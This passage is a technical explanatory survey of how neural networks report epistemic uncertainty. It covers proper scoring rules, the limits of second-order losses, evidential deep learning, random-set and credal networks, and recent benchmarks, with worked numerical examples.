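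Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices. Every day it adds more traders to its simulation and looks for prices at which their combined bets make no profit. The price of every provable sentence approaches 1, and together the prices approach a consistent probability distribution. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the algorithm eventually gives them high prices about as quickly as they are listed, even when the proofs take far longer to find. The algorithm is much too slow to run on sizable problems, and the theorem puts no limit on how long a particular price may take to get close to right.

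## Why training rarely rewards an honest report of ignorance

In logical induction, a wrong price costs the market money, and the threat of losses pushes prices towards sensible probabilities. Neural network training works similarly, by adjusting the network's weights to reduce a total penalty, called the loss. With the right penalty, a network learns accurate probabilities from examples that contain only outcomes. Researchers have used the same method to try to teach networks to report their own ignorance, with much less success.

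### Penalties that make honesty pay

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has flu with probability 0.7 and has to submit a forecast q. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The doctor therefore pays −ln(q) if the patient has flu and −ln(1 − q) otherwise, and expects to pay

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

| Forecast q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
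|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty whatever the doctor believes, so the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. It is also strictly proper, because every dishonest forecast has a higher expected penalty. Squared error is strictly proper too.

A network can learn probabilities from such a score even though each label records only whether one patient had flu. If it cannot distinguish between a thousand patients, and 700 of them have flu, its total penalty is a thousand times the expression above, and training moves its output towards 0.7. Most data sets contain each patient only once. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that learning then depends on the assumption that similar cases have similar probabilities.

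### Why the same method fails one level up

Now suppose the doctor does not know whether the flu rate among such patients is 0.5 or 0.9, and considers both equally likely. An honest second-order report would give each rate a weight of one half. One way to score this report is to average the expected penalties for the two rates, which gives (0.693 + 0.765) / 2 = 0.729. The doctor would get a lower expected penalty, 0.611, by claiming to be certain that the rate is 0.7.

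This method always rewards exaggerated certainty. The averaged penalty is linear in the weights, and an average can never be lower than the lowest number in it. The report with the lowest penalty is therefore a point mass, with all its weight on the single best rate. Bengs and colleagues proved this for a broad class of losses that includes the logarithmic score and squared error. After three heads in four tosses, the best report is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.75, the same as after 750,000 heads in a million.

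The other obvious method averages the rates first and then scores the average. The doctor's penalty is then 0.611 for the honest report, for the false claim of certainty, and for any other report with a mean of 0.7, so this method neither punishes nor rewards honesty.

Changing the penalty cannot solve the problem. A doctor who is sure that the flu rate is 0.7 and one who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely both give the next patient a 0.7 probability of flu. Any given report therefore has the same expected penalty for both doctors, so no rule can make each strictly prefer to report their own belief. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) attribute the difficulty to the data, because the report is about probabilities but the penalty depends only on an observed outcome. They conclude that learning about one's own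 ignorance requires a prior, which then influences how much ignorance the learner reports.

Their theorems go further and state that, under certain conditions, no second-order penalty is even weakly proper. A penalty is weakly proper if an honest report always at least ties for best. One of the conditions is that the penalty for an outcome is lower exactly when the report's mean probability for that outcome is higher. For yes-or-no questions, squared error on the mean meets this condition, yet an honest report always ties for best. The claim is therefore too strong as stated, but the practical conclusion still holds, because training does not favor an honest report that only ties with others.

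The two doctors make different predictions about pairs of outcomes that share the same unknown rate. The doctor who is sure of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.7² = 0.49 that the next two patients both have flu, while the undecided doctor gives (0.25 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.53. A proper score for pairs of patients could therefore reward the two doctors for different reports. But this requires knowing which patients share a rate, and ordinary training data do not contain that information.

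### Scoring a set of probabilities

Forecasters can also express ignorance with a credal set, such as "the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8". *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no strictly proper score exists for such reports. In the paper's setting, a forecaster prefers one report to another only if its expected score is at least as good under every distribution in the forecaster's set. For a score to be strictly proper, the honest report must meet this standard against every alternative and be strictly better under at least one distribution.

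A second forecaster, who believes that the chance of rain is exactly 0.6, shows why this is impossible. If the chance really is 0.6, the first forecaster's honest report, "between 0.6 and 0.8", has to score at least as well as "exactly 0.6". But "exactly 0.6" is the second forecaster's honest report, so under the same chance it has to score strictly better than "between 0.6 and 0.8". Without the word "strictly", the only possible score is one that gives every report the same value. Singh and colleagues cite similar results going back to 2012.

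The theorem assumes that the forecaster hears nothing from the person who will use the forecast. Singh and colleagues avoid its conclusion by letting the two communicate. The user announces the odds of using each of several rules for turning the reported set of probabilities into a decision, such as averaging over the set or assuming the worst. After receiving the report, the user picks a rule at random according to those odds and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. A single known rule is not enough, because if the user always acts on the midpoint, "exactly 0.7" earns as much as "between 0.6 and 0.8".

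In a simplified version with penalties from the logarithmic score, the user tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act on the lower or the upper end of the set. The forecaster is supposed to use the same end when judging a report's penalty. Honest reporting is then the better choice, because the honest set has an expected penalty of 0.587, compared with 0.611 for "exactly 0.7".

The scheme depends on the forecaster being willing to judge reports as the user does. A forecaster who always judges by the midpoint expects a penalty of 0.636 for the honest set, and will report "exactly 0.7" instead. Training a network doesn't involve the user's way of judging, because the penalties come from what actually happens. If it rains on 70% of similar days, training with this score would push both ends of the set to 0.7. Singh and colleagues leave applications in machine learning to future work.

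### Evidential deep learning

Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced evidential deep learning in 2018. It trains a single network to produce a second-order report in one pass, which is much cheaper than running the many networks of an ensemble. It gets its vocabulary from subjective logic, a relative of belief-function theory. For K possible answers, the network works as Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*:

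1. It calculates a score for each answer, and a function that is never negative turns the score into an amount of evidence, e.
2. It adds 1 to each amount. The results, α = e + 1, are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the probabilities of the K answers. Larger parameters make it narrower.
3. It adds up the parameters to get the total S.
4. The belief in each answer is e / S and the uncertainty is K / S. Together they sum to 1.
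5. The probability of each answer is α / S.

| Evidence for flu, cold, allergy | S | Beliefs | Uncertainty | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 each |
| 6, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 153 | 0.33 each | 0.02 | 0.33 each |

The first and last rows show why the method is appealing. Their probabilities are the same, but their uncertainty values distinguish an unfamiliar patient from one whose symptoms fit all three conditions equally well.

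This scheme keeps part of belief-function theory. The second row is a mass function with 0.6 on flu, 0.1 on a cold and 0.3 on the whole frame. Belief in flu is 0.6, its plausibility is 0.9, and the probabilities in the last column are the pignistic ones, since each diagnosis gets a third of the 0.3. But the network can put mass only on single answers and the whole frame, so it can't represent the medical test that put 0.8 on "flu or cold". The closest it can come is evidence of 6, 6 and 0, which gives flu and a cold a belief of 0.4 each, although the test supported neither of them individually. Some newer networks do put mass on sets of several answers. The scheme also drops Dempster's rule and the separate bodies of evidence it combined. In an expert system, a mass of 0.6 recorded someone's judgement of a piece of evidence, whereas this network learns to output whatever masses reduce its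 training loss.

### What the evidence measures

The loss in evidential deep learning usually has two parts. The first is the averaged penalty, which on its own leads to a point mass. The second penalizes the network for moving away from a Dirichlet distribution that treats all probabilities as equally likely. The developer sets the weight of this second part by choosing a constant λ.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what this combination rewards. They found that several methods with different justifications have equivalent losses. With the logarithmic score, the ideal parameter for each answer is

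α = 1 + (true probability of the answer) / λ.

For patients whose true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives:

| λ | Parameters for flu, cold, allergy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.03 |

The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. A Bayesian who started with all parameters at 1 and saw n such patients would end up with parameters of about 1 + n × (true probability). The network's output therefore matches that of a Bayesian who saw 1/λ patients of each kind, however many were in the training data. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the reported uncertainty is also the same for every kind of patient in the training data, common or rare. The squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues used also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for it.

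Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training four methods of this family on samples of different sizes. Accuracy on new examples rose as the samples grew, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty depended on λ, although it should depend only on the data.

Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that a small λ makes a network too certain and a large one makes it too uncertain. Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs, which take the entropy of a point mass to be 0 when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, no λ above 0 leads to a point mass. The argument about the averaged penalty by itself does not depend on this entropy value.

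The simulated coin tosses in the 2022 paper are also weaker evidence than they seem. The paper measures the spread of the report on a scale from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the spread falls from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, roughly as it should for a sensible learner. But these figures match a penalty applied once to the whole series, while the paper's loss applies it to every toss. A single penalty works for a coin because all the tosses share one probability. In a network trained on 10,000 patients, a single penalty would make each report as confident as if all 10,000 had been exactly like the patient in question.

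### Checking a report of ignorance

Proper scoring rules can still help measure how much ignorance a report expresses. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) derives such measures for credal sets and second-order distributions. These measures are calculated from the report as it stands, so checking whether the ignorance is genuine requires some other standard.

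*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for the uncertainty an evidential network reports. If a developer could repeatedly collect new training data and train an ordinary network each time, the predictions would vary. The amount of variation shows how much the original prediction depended on which data happened to be collected, and an evidential network should report about the same amount of uncertainty.

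They tested this on artificial data, where new samples are easy to collect. Each example had one input x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 × sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and repeated the sampling 100 times to get the reference.

The results matched the theory. With the averaged penalty alone, the evidential network was almost completely certain at every sample size, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty on certainty, weighted by λ, widened its reports, but they remained far from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no data. Values of λ from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference to the overall mismatch. When the loss used the mean probability instead, networks trained on the same 1,000 examples from different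 starting points output very different amounts of evidence. Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a group, which is unrelated to how much information the data contain.

The reference does not capture all ignorance, and Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that it does. A hundred networks with the same blind spot will agree with one another, just as ten copies of a language model repeat the same error. But a method that cannot match even this reference on a problem with one input is unlikely to measure ignorance meaningfully on harder problems.

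Outside simulations, developers seldom have a hundred fresh data sets. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a test for yes-or-no questions that needs only ordinary labelled data. It extends calibration from single probabilities to second-order reports. Among cases that receive the same report, the share of positive outcomes should equal the report's mean. Suppose a network gives a mean flu probability of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients, with a narrow report for one group and a wide report for the other. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second have flu, the network passes an ordinary calibration test, because 70% of all the patients have flu, but it fails Hoarau's test, because neither group's rate matches the reported mean.

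Hoarau also describes the test as a check that the variance of a report matches the true error of the predictions within it. That is less informative than it sounds. If f is the actual share of positive outcomes, then

average squared error of the predictions = variance + (mean − f)².

Whenever the mean is right, the error equals the variance, however wide the report is. If 70% of a group has flu, a report that is certain of 0.7 and one split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 both pass the test. By Hoarau's own theorem, the spread of a calibrated report adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. The test can therefore detect a network whose probabilities are wrong when it reports high or low certainty, but it cannot show that the reported amount of ignorance is correct. The same limit prevents a penalty from rewarding honest second-order reports.

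Hoarau applied the test to the CIFAR-10 image collection after turning its ten classes into ten yes-or-no tasks. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network, MC-Dropout and DropConnect, did well. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods the test was designed for. The experiment did not include an evidential network.

### Repairs, and the case for a rough guide

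The most promising repair adds the data that is normally missing from training, which is a set of several probabilities for each input. Shen and colleagues train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to match the spread of their predictions. The loss can then reward the right amount of spread. In their experiments, the reported uncertainty did shrink as data accumulated. The method was also the best or nearly the best at detecting out-of-distribution images and at identifying its own mistakes. Developers have to train all the extra networks, but only the final one has to run afterwards. The final network learns to report accurately how much the other networks disagree, so it can still report too little uncertainty where they all make the same mistake.

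Pandey and colleagues address a different fault, which is that the network learns least from training examples that produce no evidence for any answer. The usual functions for calculating evidence are flat or nearly flat at that point, so the algorithm gets almost no signal about how to change the weights. One version reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, far below an ordinary network. Pandey and colleagues add a term to the loss that encourages evidence for the correct answer even when the network starts with none. This helps the network learn, but it does not clarify what the amount of evidence means.

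Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method by reinterpreting it. They treat the evidence as imaginary observations in a Bayesian update whose strength the developer can adjust. Under this reading, K / S measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, which they call "distributional uncertainty", and they accept that it does not vanish as data grow. To support the reading, they show that K / S rises and falls with two standard measures of spread. This agreement is almost guaranteed, because all three numbers come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble, which comes from a separate source, followed a different pattern as the team corrupted the test images.

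The revised method, GEDL, lets the strength of the prior vary with the evidence and replaces the usual schedule for λ. The table compares it with the original method and with R-EDL, an earlier variant. The last two rows show how well each method's stated uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from those in another collection, scored out of 100, with the standard deviation across runs.

| | Original | R-EDL | GEDL |
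|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Detecting photographs of house numbers | 79.1 ± 3.7 | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 92.6 ± 6.0 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 images | 84.2 ± 0.7 | 87.7 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 5.1 |

GEDL does better on house numbers, but its results vary much more from run to run. R-EDL has the higher average on the CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data.

Detection scores such as these depend only on whether unfamiliar images get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this explains why evidential networks do well in such tests even though the uncertainty values they output have no clear meaning. Shen and colleagues agree that the networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a smaller λ always improved detection, because it makes the network output more evidence for familiar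 images and so makes unfamiliar ones easier to distinguish.

Some users of evidential deep learning accept the criticism and keep the method. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) use it to interpret clicks on search results. Their model multiplies the probability that a user looks at a position on the page by the probability that the item there is attractive. A click rate of 0.2 could mean 0.8 × 0.25 or 0.4 × 0.5, so a single best estimate can leave out a great deal of doubt. They show that their loss is lowest when the network's output indicates complete certainty. They still use the method, citing Nis Meinert and colleagues' argument that it is a useful heuristic and a reasonable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

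That defence is sound when a program only has to rank cases. A search company can use the ranking to choose which items to show more often to learn about them, and a hospital can send the 50 scans with the highest uncertainty to a specialist. The defence does not work when the decision depends on how large the uncertainty is. To decide whether another test is worth its cost, a doctor needs to know how likely the result is to change the treatment. She cannot learn that from an uncertainty of 0.23 that would have been 0.03 with a different λ.

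## Neural networks that output belief functions and sets of probabilities

An evidential network can put mass only on single answers and on the whole frame, so it cannot represent the belief that a patient has either flu or a cold. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network that can, because it outputs a belief function over the classes. A random set is a set drawn by chance, and when the list of answers is finite, the probabilities of drawing each set form a mass function. The same researchers, based mainly at Oxford Brookes University and KU Leuven, have also built networks that output credal sets.

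### From labels to masses

With N classes, a network would need 2^N outputs to give every set its own belief. The random-set network gets by with far fewer, because a program chooses the sets before training:

1. An ordinary trained network turns each training image into a list of features. The program compresses the list to three numbers, so that each image becomes a point in space.
2. The program fits a bell-shaped cloud to the points of each class and draws an ellipsoid around 95% of it.
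3. For a set of classes, it divides the volume that all their ellipsoids share by the volume that they cover together. The K sets with the highest ratios join the single classes as the network's outputs.
4. Each label becomes a list of ones and zeros. A picture of a cat gets 1 for every set that contains "cat" and 0 for every other set.
5. The network learns to predict this list, with a separate logarithmic score for each output. Two small penalties discourage negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1.
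6. For a new image, the program calculates masses from the predicted beliefs. It changes negative masses to 0 and gives the whole frame whatever is missing from 1.
7. It converts the masses to pignistic probabilities.

For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, K was 20, so the network had 30 outputs instead of 1,024. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, K was 3,000. Choosing the sets took two minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet.

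The calculation in step 6 is called Möbius inversion:

m(A) = the sum of (−1)^d × Bel(B) over all B contained in A,

where d is the number of members of A that B lacks. For a pair of classes, the mass is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members. Suppose the patient's three diagnoses are the classes and "flu or cold" is the only larger set that the program kept:

| Set | Belief | Mass |
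|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Allergy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flu or cold | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Whole frame | not an output | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

The pignistic probabilities are 0.633 for flu, 0.233 for a cold and 0.133 for an allergy. The probability of flu can be anything from its belief, 0.5, to its plausibility, 0.8. Manchingal and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of this range for the most likely class, here 0.3. They also use the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

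The outputs can contradict each other. If the network gave "flu or cold" a belief of only 0.5, the mass of the pair would be −0.1. The program would change that mass to 0 and assign 0.3 to the whole frame, so the contradiction would appear in the result as ignorance.

### What the training rewards

Each training image in this scheme is still labelled with a single class, never with a set such as "cat or dog". Since the logarithmic score is proper, the best output for each set of classes is the probability that the true class belongs to it. For patients whose true probabilities are 0.7 for flu, 0.2 for a cold and 0.1 for an allergy, the best output for "flu or cold" is 0.9, so the mass of the pair is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the belief function becomes an ordinary probability distribution and the range shrinks to a point.

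In this respect the method is better than evidential deep learning, where the reported uncertainty can stay the same however much data the network was trained on. But the loss does not specify how wide the range should be when data are scarce. The width comes from outputs that do not add up, and the labels contain nothing to correct it. Manchingal and colleagues describe the model as "unaware that it is learning for sets of outcomes".

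The outputs probably conflict more on unfamiliar images because training has not made them consistent there. The measured widths fit this explanation, averaging 0.007 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.26 on photographs of house numbers and 0.59 on photographs of landscapes and streets. On ImageNet the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of 0.24 for familiar images and 0.27 for ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar images selected because they fool classifiers.

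### Networks that output ranges of probabilities

Credal networks skip the masses and work with a lower and an upper probability for each class. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, describe three kinds:

- **Interval networks** calculate with ranges instead of single numbers, so that one network produces a range for each class.
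- **Credal deep ensembles** consist of several networks that each output lower and upper bounds. Their loss borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data less favourable than the training data.
- **The credal wrapper** takes the predictions of an ordinary ensemble or Bayesian network and records the lowest and highest probability that each class received.

The wrapper is the easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose three networks assess the same patient:

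| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Range | One distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.629 |
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.229 |
| Allergy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.143 |

The last column is the intersection probability, which places each class's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound. The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1, and the ranges have a total width of 0.7, so the fraction is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. The ordinary average of the three networks is similar, at 0.6, 0.267 and 0.133.

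The wrapper needs no new training, but it adds no information and loses some, because its ranges allow distributions that no mixture of the three networks would produce, such as 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

### The inventors' own tests

Manchingal and colleagues compared the random-set network with an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks and several other methods. The table includes two Bayesian methods, one based on the Laplace approximation and the other on variational inference. Detection scores are out of 100, and guessing would score 50.

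| | Random-set | Ensemble | Laplace | Variational | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 93.5% | 92.7% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10: calibration error | 4.84% | 4.82% | 5.85% | 5.21% | 6.69% |
| CIFAR-10: detecting house numbers | 94.9 | 93.8 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10: milliseconds per image | 1.9 | 13,164 | 7.1 | 340 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet: accuracy | 79.9% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 62.6% | 78.6% |
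| ImageNet: calibration error | 14.2% | 19.4% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet: detecting ImageNet-O | 60.4 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 50.6 | 54.3 |

The random-set network is as fast as an ordinary one and does slightly better than the ensemble on most measures. Its lead is larger in calibration on ImageNet and in detecting the landscape and street photographs, where it scored 97.4, compared with 94.3 for the ensemble and 87.8 for the ordinary network. Every method did poorly on ImageNet-O.

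The ensemble's reported running time of 13 seconds probably includes something besides running the networks, such as loading the models, because five networks that take 1.9 milliseconds each need only about 10 milliseconds. The Bayesian results also need some caution, since an accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 is low for this type of network. The team trained every method with the same architecture and schedule instead of tuning each one, and it notes that the results may differ from those in the original papers. This prevents the team from favouring its own method through extra tuning, but it can leave a rival far below its best.

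Manchingal and colleagues take the higher accuracy as proof that modelling epistemic uncertainty brings predictions closer to the truth. A simpler explanation is that learning to recognise "cat or dog" provides useful extra training. The gain also depends on the architecture. The random-set version of a vision transformer was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (86.8% against 87.2%). The detection scores are calculated from the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, so they describe a single distribution, not the width of a set.

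### The case for "epistemic AI"

The 2025 position paper bases a research programme on these networks. It argues that a learner should begin in ignorance and become less ignorant only as far as the data justify. Its example of an unknown pack of cards, which may lack some cards or contain jokers, makes the same point as Dubois and Prade's example of an unfamiliar coin.

As with the coin, a Bayesian can put a prior on the possibilities. Manchingal and colleagues accept this, but they object to the choice of prior, to the amount of computation large models require, and to averaging over the packs, which produces a single number again. They also object that ensembles take a lot of computation and that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. They want more research on sets of probabilities, but do not want to abandon Bayesian methods.

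The random-set network also ends with a single distribution, which weakens the objection to averaging. A program can keep the ensemble members' separate predictions just as it can keep the masses. Complete ignorance would be a belief of 0 in every set except the whole frame. An untrained random-set network typically outputs about 0.5 for every set instead, so it has to learn caution during training.

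Manchingal and colleagues found that their four methods did better than Bayesian and ensemble rivals on CIFAR-10 in both detection and calibration, though these are again the inventors' own comparisons. The researchers leave open whether such representations can scale to foundation models and very large data sets. They also acknowledge that most of the methods have no statistical coverage guarantee unless someone adds conformal prediction. A range from 0.5 to 0.8 for flu is not guaranteed to contain the actual rate among such patients.

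Evaluation remains a gap because standard scores apply to a single distribution, not a set. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), proposes a measure that adds how far the set is from the correct answer to how imprecise it is. Someone has to decide how much weight to give imprecision, and that choice may change which method looks best. According to the position paper, researchers still want an accepted common measure. They may not get one, since Singh and colleagues proved that no strictly proper score exists for sets of probabilities unless the forecaster and the user communicate.

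### How to test a claim of ignorance

The most useful outside comparison is *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark led from LMU Munich. It covers several credal methods, including the wrapper, but not the random-set network.

On ImageNet, the team tested selective prediction, in which a method gives no answer for the images where its uncertainty is highest. A single ordinary network was hard to beat. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and second-order distributions, so that choice seemed to matter less than how the underlying ensemble was built. A credal method and a plain deep ensemble were among the methods that clearly beat the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images. Evidential networks did badly on both tasks.

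Another test was active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. In theory, a measure of ignorance should help most here. On two tabular data sets, no method did better than an ordinary network that picked cases where its two most likely answers had similar probabilities. Most did not beat an ordinary network that picked cases at random. On CIFAR-10, ensembles and their credal versions did better, but mainly because they were already better predictors.

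Hofman and colleagues could also check the credal sets directly, using a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that about 50 people had labelled. If 35 of 50 people see a cat in a blurry picture, the probability of "cat" is roughly 0.7, and a good credal set should contain the distribution of votes. The methods whose sets contained this distribution more often also had larger, less informative sets, so no method was clearly best in the benchmark.

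*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data to check whether the usual tests measure the same thing. Its standard is regret, the part of a prediction's expected penalty that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have avoided. In the earlier example with a flu rate of 0.7, a network that predicts 0.9 has a regret of 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. A network that gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 has zero regret, even though it cannot predict the toss.

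The team showed that each task needs a different score, and ranked fourteen methods on every task. A rank correlation of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on two tasks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | Ideal score for an input | Rank correlation with the regret task |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar images | How much more common it is among unfamiliar data than among familiar data | 0.18 for similar images, 0.04 for very different ones |
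| Active learning | How much its label would reduce errors after retraining | 0.18 |
| Selective prediction | The whole expected penalty | 0.96 |

Two runs of the regret task ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the low figures. The disagreement varies with the data. On photographs of faces with guesses of the person's age, the correlation between regret and detection was 0.64 or 0.47. The team also chose new training labels by the true regret, which is never available in practice. Choosing by simple scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, generally yielded better labels.

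The study does not rank random-set or credal networks, because they are not among the families of methods it lists. But its results limit what we can conclude from those networks' detection scores. A network can be good at detecting that photographs of house numbers are unlike its training images and still estimate poorly how wrong its prediction is for a photograph of a cat. Regret is also an imperfect standard, because it requires many labels for each image and the votes only approximate the true probabilities.

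### Labels that are themselves imprecise

If each training image is labelled with a single class, a network cannot learn from the labels what an annotator was unsure about. Wang and Chau's *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (September 2026) uses credal sets as labels instead. The patient's test from the earlier example would fit this scheme well, since "flu or cold has a probability of at least 0.8" describes such a set.

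Few data sets contain statements like that, so Wang and Chau construct the sets from votes. Suppose seven of ten annotators see a cat in a picture, two see a dog and one sees a fox. The label becomes every distribution that gives "cat" at least 0.7, with the other 0.3 left open. The network has two sets of outputs, called heads:

- The pessimistic head minimises the worst penalty that the label allows. During training, its target puts the open 0.3 on the class that the head considers least likely.
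- The optimistic head minimises the best penalty. Its target puts the open 0.3 on the class that the head considers most likely.

If each head could fit this label perfectly, the pessimistic one would output 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the optimistic one 1, 0 and 0. The network's credal set consists of these two distributions and all mixtures of them. The distance between the two outputs, here 0.3, measures the epistemic uncertainty, and their average gives a single prediction of 0.85 for "cat".

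Here the imprecision comes from the data, unlike in the random-set network, but the method for turning votes into sets ignores the number of votes. The uncertainty of 0.3 is just the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority, so it would be the same if 700 of 1,000 people had seen a cat. With that many votes, the probability of "cat" would be known quite precisely, and the remaining uncertainty would be almost entirely aleatoric. A single annotator who says "cat" produces a label with no imprecision, although one vote is the weakest evidence of the three. The average of 0.85 is also higher than the 70% of votes it came from.

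Wang and Chau prove an upper limit on the average prediction's error, and this limit rises as the labels become less precise. The proof assumes that every set contains the true distribution, which can easily be false with ten annotators. If 60% of all people would see a cat, a sample of ten splits seven to three in favour of "cat" about one time in five, and the label then excludes the true distribution. In their own tests, with human votes, another model's predictions and artificially softened labels, the method balanced accuracy, calibration and appropriate abstention well. The general idea of imprecise labels is more promising than this particular method. An expert who can rule out one disease but cannot choose between two others could say so in the label, much as experts did for the older programs.

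### Modelling the inputs as well

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, think that most methods leave out a whole kind of uncertainty. A classifier learns p(y|x, D), the probability of a label y for an input x given the training data D. It does not learn how likely the input itself is. They call doubt about whether an input belongs to the familiar kind "domain uncertainty", and they want models to learn the joint distribution:

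p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) × p(y|x, D).

Part of their argument is that when the predictions of M equally weighted networks are averaged, disagreement among the networks can add at most ln(M) to the entropy. For five networks the limit is 1.61, while complete uncertainty among ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. Beyond some point, a more unusual input cannot increase this measure of disagreement. The limit matters most when there are many classes. With three diagnoses, the number of classes already limits disagreement to ln(3), or 1.10, so adding a fourth network would not raise the maximum.

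A more serious problem is that all the networks may extrapolate in the same wrong direction and therefore agree. Aldomà and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, so a program that rejected every uncertain image would have rejected many valid ones. Epistemic uncertainty was not consistently higher for the house numbers either.

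Learning p(x|D) would address this directly, but it is not enough for ideal detection. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the best detector compares how common an input is among unfamiliar data with how common it is among familiar data, and p(x|D) describes only the familiar data. It ranks inputs correctly if unfamiliar ones are equally likely to turn up anywhere. Otherwise, a scan of a rare disease can look more suspicious than a common scanner fault. The joint distribution is also still a single distribution, so someone who thinks labels need credal sets could argue that inputs need them too.

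### What remains of belief-function theory

As in evidential networks, the masses no longer represent anyone's judgement of a piece of evidence. In the network example, the program got the 0.2 on "flu or cold" by subtracting two outputs from a third.

The network also drops most of the sets. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet form 499,500 pairs, and the network keeps at most 3,000 sets with more than one class. It picks them by how much the classes overlap in the training images, so it can only represent confusions that were already familiar from training. If "flu or allergy" is not on the list, the network has to split that doubt between the two diagnoses or assign it to the whole frame. Dropping sets does not seem to hurt performance. Manchingal and colleagues report that a limited number of well-chosen sets often works better than all of them, and according to the position paper, recent progress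 came from the discovery that the theory's full expressive power is unnecessary.

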